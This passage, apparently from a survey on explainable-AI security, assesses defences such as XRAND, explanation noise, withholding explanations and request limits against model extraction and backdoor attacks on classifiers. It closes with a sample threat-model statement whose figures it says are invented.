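1. The provider adds up the SHAP scores over its own data and ranks the features. It keeps each of the top $k$ features in place with some probability and otherwise swaps it with one of the next $\tau$ features. Swaps that would distort the explanations less are more likely.
2. For each explanation that it sends, the provider adjusts the scores just enough to fit the new order.

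The guarantee is a form of *local differential privacy*. For any two sets of true scores, the probability of a given result for top feature $i$ differs by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon_i}$. The total privacy budget $\varepsilon$ is the sum of the $\varepsilon_i$, and a smaller budget means stronger protection. With $\varepsilon=1$ shared equally among ten features, each factor is at most $e^{0.1}$, or about 1.11, so an adversary can infer very little about the true order from the result.

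The experiments used $\tau=50$. By Nguyen and colleagues' formula, each of ten top features then has at most about a 2% chance of keeping its place at $\varepsilon=1$ and a 5% chance at $\varepsilon=10$. When 1% of the training files were poisoned, the defence cut the share of malware carrying the trigger that got past a tree-based detector from 77.8% to 10.2% at $\varepsilon=1$. For a neural network, it cut the share to 5.3% at $\varepsilon=10$.

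Nguyen and colleagues also report that the explanations stayed faithful. When they erased the top 20% of features in each explanation, the prediction changed by a similar amount with and without XRAND. This is a weak test of what users would notice. The data have 2,351 features, so the top 20% is about 470, while XRAND with $k=10$ rearranges only the first 60. Most of the erased features would be the same either way, even if nearly all of the ten that a user reads had changed.

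The backdoor attack in the main experiments also didn't adapt to the defence. An adversary who knew $k$ and $\tau$ would know that the true top ten were among the first 60, and could try combinations from that list.

XRAND has no published test against model extraction. Its guarantee is about hiding which features rank highest, whereas an extraction adversary wants to learn how the inputs determine the output. Suppose a linear model with the same 2,351 features returned SHAP scores through XRAND. About 2,290 of the scores would be unchanged, and two replies would reveal those features' weights. If the service also returned numerical predictions, the adversary would need about 60 more predictions to solve for the remaining weights, compared with 2,352 predictions if it had no explanations.

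Other tests of noise give mixed results. Simple perturbations hardly affected DMEAE, the image attack. Oksuz and colleagues report more success with a counterfactual generator that Ezzeddine and others built to satisfy differential privacy. It lowered the surrogate's agreement with the target towards the level reached by an attack without counterfactuals, and its counterfactuals remained somewhat useful to customers. Another defence, DeepLeak, clips, masks and adds noise to explanations from many methods. It reduced leakage about who was in the training data by 46.5% to 95%, with an average loss of usefulness of at most 3.3%, but its reported tests don't cover extraction.

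Oksuz and colleagues criticise this literature for often testing defences against a fixed attacker that doesn't average repeated replies or switch to computing its own explanations. A defence against one attack can also fail to stop another. For example, differentially private training limits what an adversary can learn about individual training records, but the adversary can still copy the model.

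### Withholding explanations

Withholding explanations protects a service in ways that hiding the explanation method can't, because the adversary has no explanations to interpret. It stops Milli and colleagues' attack, which copies a network using a few gradient queries, and the exact attacks that depend on nearest counterfactuals. But the adversary can still learn from predictions, and against some services it does just as well without explanations. Withholding LIME's bin edges failed because adversaries could compute equally good ones from their own data.

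Withholding explanations is also the measure that hurts honest users the most, and in the EU a provider can't withhold them from everyone. Oksuz et al. and Allana et al. both discuss giving explanations only to people with a reason to see them, limiting the number of requests and monitoring use. A lender could send explanations to verified applicants about their own applications and give other callers only predictions. An adversary would then need many real applications, or many applicants willing to share their explanations.

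Limits on requests work less well against attacks that need few requests. For example, a limit of 100 explanations per account would barely slow an attack that copies a linear model with two explanations. An adversary can also spread its queries over several accounts, as Aïvodji and colleagues pointed out.

A service can also give faithful explanations that reveal less about its decision boundary. Oksuz and colleagues describe a defence by Zhong, Chen and Rudin (2025) that does this with logical explanations. For example, a refused applicant might receive a rule that covers their case without stating the exact income threshold.

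### A sample threat-model statement

Oksuz and colleagues recommend that attack papers report ten items, including the explanation returned, the adversary's data and a baseline that uses only predictions. The adversary's knowledge of the explainer isn't a separate item. The statement below adds it and gives results for several levels of knowledge. The service and all the figures are invented.

In an attack on a credit-scoring service, keeping the explanation method and its settings secret lowers the mean fidelity of the adversary's surrogate from 87% to 84%, and withholding the explanations lowers it to 81%. Fidelity is also 81% when the explanations are shuffled between inputs, and it is 86% when the adversary knows that the method is SHAP but not its settings. Each figure is a mean over ten retrained targets, with a 95% interval of one point either side. The service returns a label, a probability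 rounded to two decimals and a signed SHAP score for each of 20 features, computed with 200 past applications as background data. The adversary knows that the model is a tree ensemble but not its parameters, and holds 500 records from the same population as the training data, with no overlap. It may send 1,000 requests with inputs of its own choice, including any it uses for validation, and may adapt later requests to earlier replies. Adversaries without full knowledge of the method and settings use 100 of their replies to choose among five candidate explainers, or among candidate settings, and may also decide to ignore the explanations. The provider should use the 87% result to decide whether to release the scores, because it assumes that the adversary knows the method and all its settings, including the background data. The evaluation doesn't cover adversaries who collect other customers'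 explanations or who spread their requests over several accounts.
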